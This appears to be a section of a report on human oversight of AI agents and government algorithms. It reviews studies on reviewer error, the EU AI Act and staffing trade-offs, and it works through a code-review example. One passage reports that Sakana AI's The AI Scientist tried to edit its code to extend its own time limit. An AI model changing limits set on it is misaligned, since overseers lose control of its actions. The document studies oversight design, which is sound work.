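Practice will not be enough if people are poor overseers even at their best. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasized people's discretion to overrule it, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects the public, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

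Police using live facial recognition in London judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and many made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's recommendations doesn't reliably help, since several experiments found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

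Green thinks an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it never changes a sentence.

Human oversight can also shift blame to the people with the least control. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the leaders who adopted the system more responsible than the officers who used it. The Longford Royal Commission similarly looked for causes beyond the operator whom Esso had blamed.

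Green would replace this reliance on individuals with institutional oversight. A government agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For others, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm performs in tests. If the agency wanted staff to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether they could, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

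This reverses the usual burden of proof, because people would assume that human oversight doesn't work until the agency shows that it does. British regulators already ask for similar evidence when a chemical company counts an operator's response to an alarm as protection against a major accident.

Most of Green's evidence comes from predictions about people, which are unusually hard to check. A judge can't know when ruling whether a defendant will be arrested again, but a software reviewer can run the code. The findings may therefore be too pessimistic for much of the work that agents do. Still, Claude Code's users missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so people may not check work even when they can.

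Passi and Singh apply a similar argument to companies that build and use agents. They say a user can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and have enough control over it. In the systems they observed, builders concentrated on ways to intervene and neglected what users need to know and observe. This is partly because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

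Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. Builders should also explain what each setting does, and choose what to display according to the task and the user's expertise. Companies that deploy agents should secure access to a system's records and the right to an independent review before buying it. They should define what counts as an incident, including a correct answer reached by an unacceptable method. They should also decide who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or require it to repeat the work, and give those people enough time and training.

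Some limits are safer if the agent cannot change them. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer might have noticed the edit, but enforcing the limit from a separate computer would not have relied on that.

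An organization can also spread oversight over different timescales. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, a hospital radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while a developer monitors performance across many reports and a compliance officer enforces legal requirements. This helps catch errors that look trivial individually. If an agent makes the same mistake once in each of twenty teams, each team's reviewer sees only an isolated slip, so someone has to look across all the teams to recognize a fault in the agent.

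However, Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions in advance, so people must judge some of them as they happen. Approval may also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model a few months later. Green argues that after agencies adopt an algorithm, they should keep monitoring how people use it. Like Passi and Singh, Green objects to holding people responsible for systems that were not designed for oversight, but none of them wants to remove people from oversight altogether.

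That is a fair answer about responsibility, but a reviewer with plenty of time, full records and the authority to stop an agent still has to recognize that something is wrong. Formal authority may not be enough either, as the operators who waited for permission at Toledo showed.

### Leaving routine checks to machines

If an AI system is better at a task than the person reviewing it, the review may make the result worse. Imagine an AI that gets 95 of 100 decisions right. Its reviewer corrects two of the five errors but wrongly overrules four of the correct decisions, so the final number of correct decisions is:

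95 + 2 − 4 = 93

Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which found that when people were better than the AI at the task, the two together outperformed the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In a separate study of medical diagnosis, the median score was 76% for doctors who used GPT-4 and 74% for doctors who didn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

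Margondai and colleagues conclude that companies should stop adding human reviewers just to show compliance. People should decide what the system is for, handle exceptions, evaluate results where they still have the expertise, and answer for the outcome. Companies should openly automate the rest. Anthropic did something like this when it let a classifier judge most of Claude Code's actions.

Most of the 106 experiments used simpler systems than today's agents, and their results varied greatly. Human review may also be worth having even when it lowers average accuracy, if a reviewer who introduces several harmless errors also prevents one disaster.

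Selective checking may also suit reviewers better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve experts in computer science and psychology each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's likely weaknesses. But the workshops recorded how the experts felt about the work, and a method they prefer may not catch more errors.

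Bainbridge objects that people become good at handling exceptions by doing the ordinary work. A reviewer who sees only strange or risky cases may lose their sense of what normal work looks like. Gan and Gan's organization with the best checker is an extreme example. And if the machine decides what counts as an exception, the reviewer will never see the cases it wrongly classifies as routine.

People who favour automating the checks have two replies. One is to schedule unaided practice and plant errors, as Margondai and colleagues recommend, which means spending resources to maintain the skills that the first approach tries to protect. The other is to remove the need for a person to take over. Gan and Gan point out that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker or can safely delay the work until the first checker is running again.

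The second reply is convincing for most software, where decisions can usually wait, but the company has to know that its checker has failed. A checker that silently stops recognizing a kind of fault will keep approving changes, so Gan and Gan recommend testing it regularly on fresh cases, just as they would test the reviewers.

The objection is weaker when people are setting goals. Margondai and colleagues distinguish knowing what you want from being able to verify that you got it, and think the second ability is more likely to fade. But the two are hard to separate in practice. In the fruit fly laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers debated how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. Brief instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while very detailed ones already contained much of the reasoning it was supposed to do. In one small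 trial, the agent did slightly worse with the brief version. A scientist needs to know how the analysis could go wrong both to decide which details matter and to check the analysis afterward.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Gan and Gan, Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

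Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of certain regulated products. An agent that writes code for an online shop would usually fall outside these categories.

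Together, the two articles divide responsibility between builders and deployers, as Passi and Singh recommend. Under them, an overseer needs skill as well as a title. But Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without an automated component. A reviewer could therefore be well qualified when a company appoints them and much less capable three years later. The American rules for reactor operators go further by requiring regular shifts and an annual test.

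Margondai and colleagues want regulators to set measurable standards, such as the share of errors that people and machines must catch together. Such standards would be harder to meet by just having someone sign off than a requirement to have a human in the loop. But companies would have a reason to choose easy test errors, so someone independent would need to choose them.

### One reviewer's job under each answer

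Suppose a company's agents submit 40 changes a day to the code of its online shop. An automated checker examines each change, and then an experienced developer reviews it. The developer has five hours a day for this, or seven and a half minutes per change. One of the changes is the gift-card feature that passes its tests but lets two people spend the same $50 at once, and a hurried reviewer might easily approve it.

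If the company decided to maintain the reviewer's skill, it would have the reviewer record a verdict on some changes before seeing the checker's, and spend four hours a week writing or repairing code without AI. It would also plant errors in some of the changes. A developer who had recently fixed a similar payment fault by hand would be more likely to wonder what happens when two payments arrive together.

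But the practice would take up part of the reviewer's week. If it replaces four of the 25 hours of reviewing, the time for each change falls from seven and a half minutes to just over six. Unless the company accepts fewer changes or hires another reviewer, the practice could make the daily reviews worse. Measuring the benefit would also be slow. At two planted errors a week, one reviewer would take almost a year to see 100, so the company would need to hold separate tests or combine the results of several reviewers.

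If the company wanted to depend less on the reviewer, it would first test whether anyone could catch serious faults at this pace. If nobody could, it would have to reduce the number of changes or add staff before using the agents. It would stop rewarding developers for volume, keep the agents away from the live customer database, and let the reviewer halt a release without asking a manager. It could also make the database process payments from each gift card one at a time and refuse any that exceeded the balance. Then the faulty code could not spend the same money twice, even if everyone missed the fault. Like a plant's automatic shutdown system, this safeguard would protect only against dangers that somebody had thought of beforehand.

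If the company automated the routine checking, the checker might approve 30 of the 40 changes. The other ten, which involve payments, customer data or actions that nobody can undo, would go to the reviewer, who could spend half an hour on each. Before the agents started, the reviewer would also write down what must always be true, for example that nobody can spend a gift card's balance twice, and have this turned into a test. The reviewer would examine the gift-card change properly, but would not see a similar fault in a change that the checker had classified as cosmetic.

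The differences would be clearest when the checker was unavailable. A reviewer who had kept in practice could examine the most urgent changes alone. A company that had planned for the failure would already have decided which changes must wait and who could make an exception. A company that relied on machines for routine checks would need a second checker, or would have to stop releasing changes until the first one worked again.

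The company could combine much of this by taking a little time from the review of risky changes. Each day, the reviewer could also examine two of the 30 routine changes, chosen at random, spending 15 minutes on each without seeing the checker's verdict. That would leave 27 minutes instead of 30 for each of the ten risky changes. The reviewer would keep seeing ordinary work and might find faults that the checker missed. Over 250 working days, they would examine 500 routine changes. If 1% of the changes that the checker approved were faulty, about five of the 500 would contain a fault, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it.
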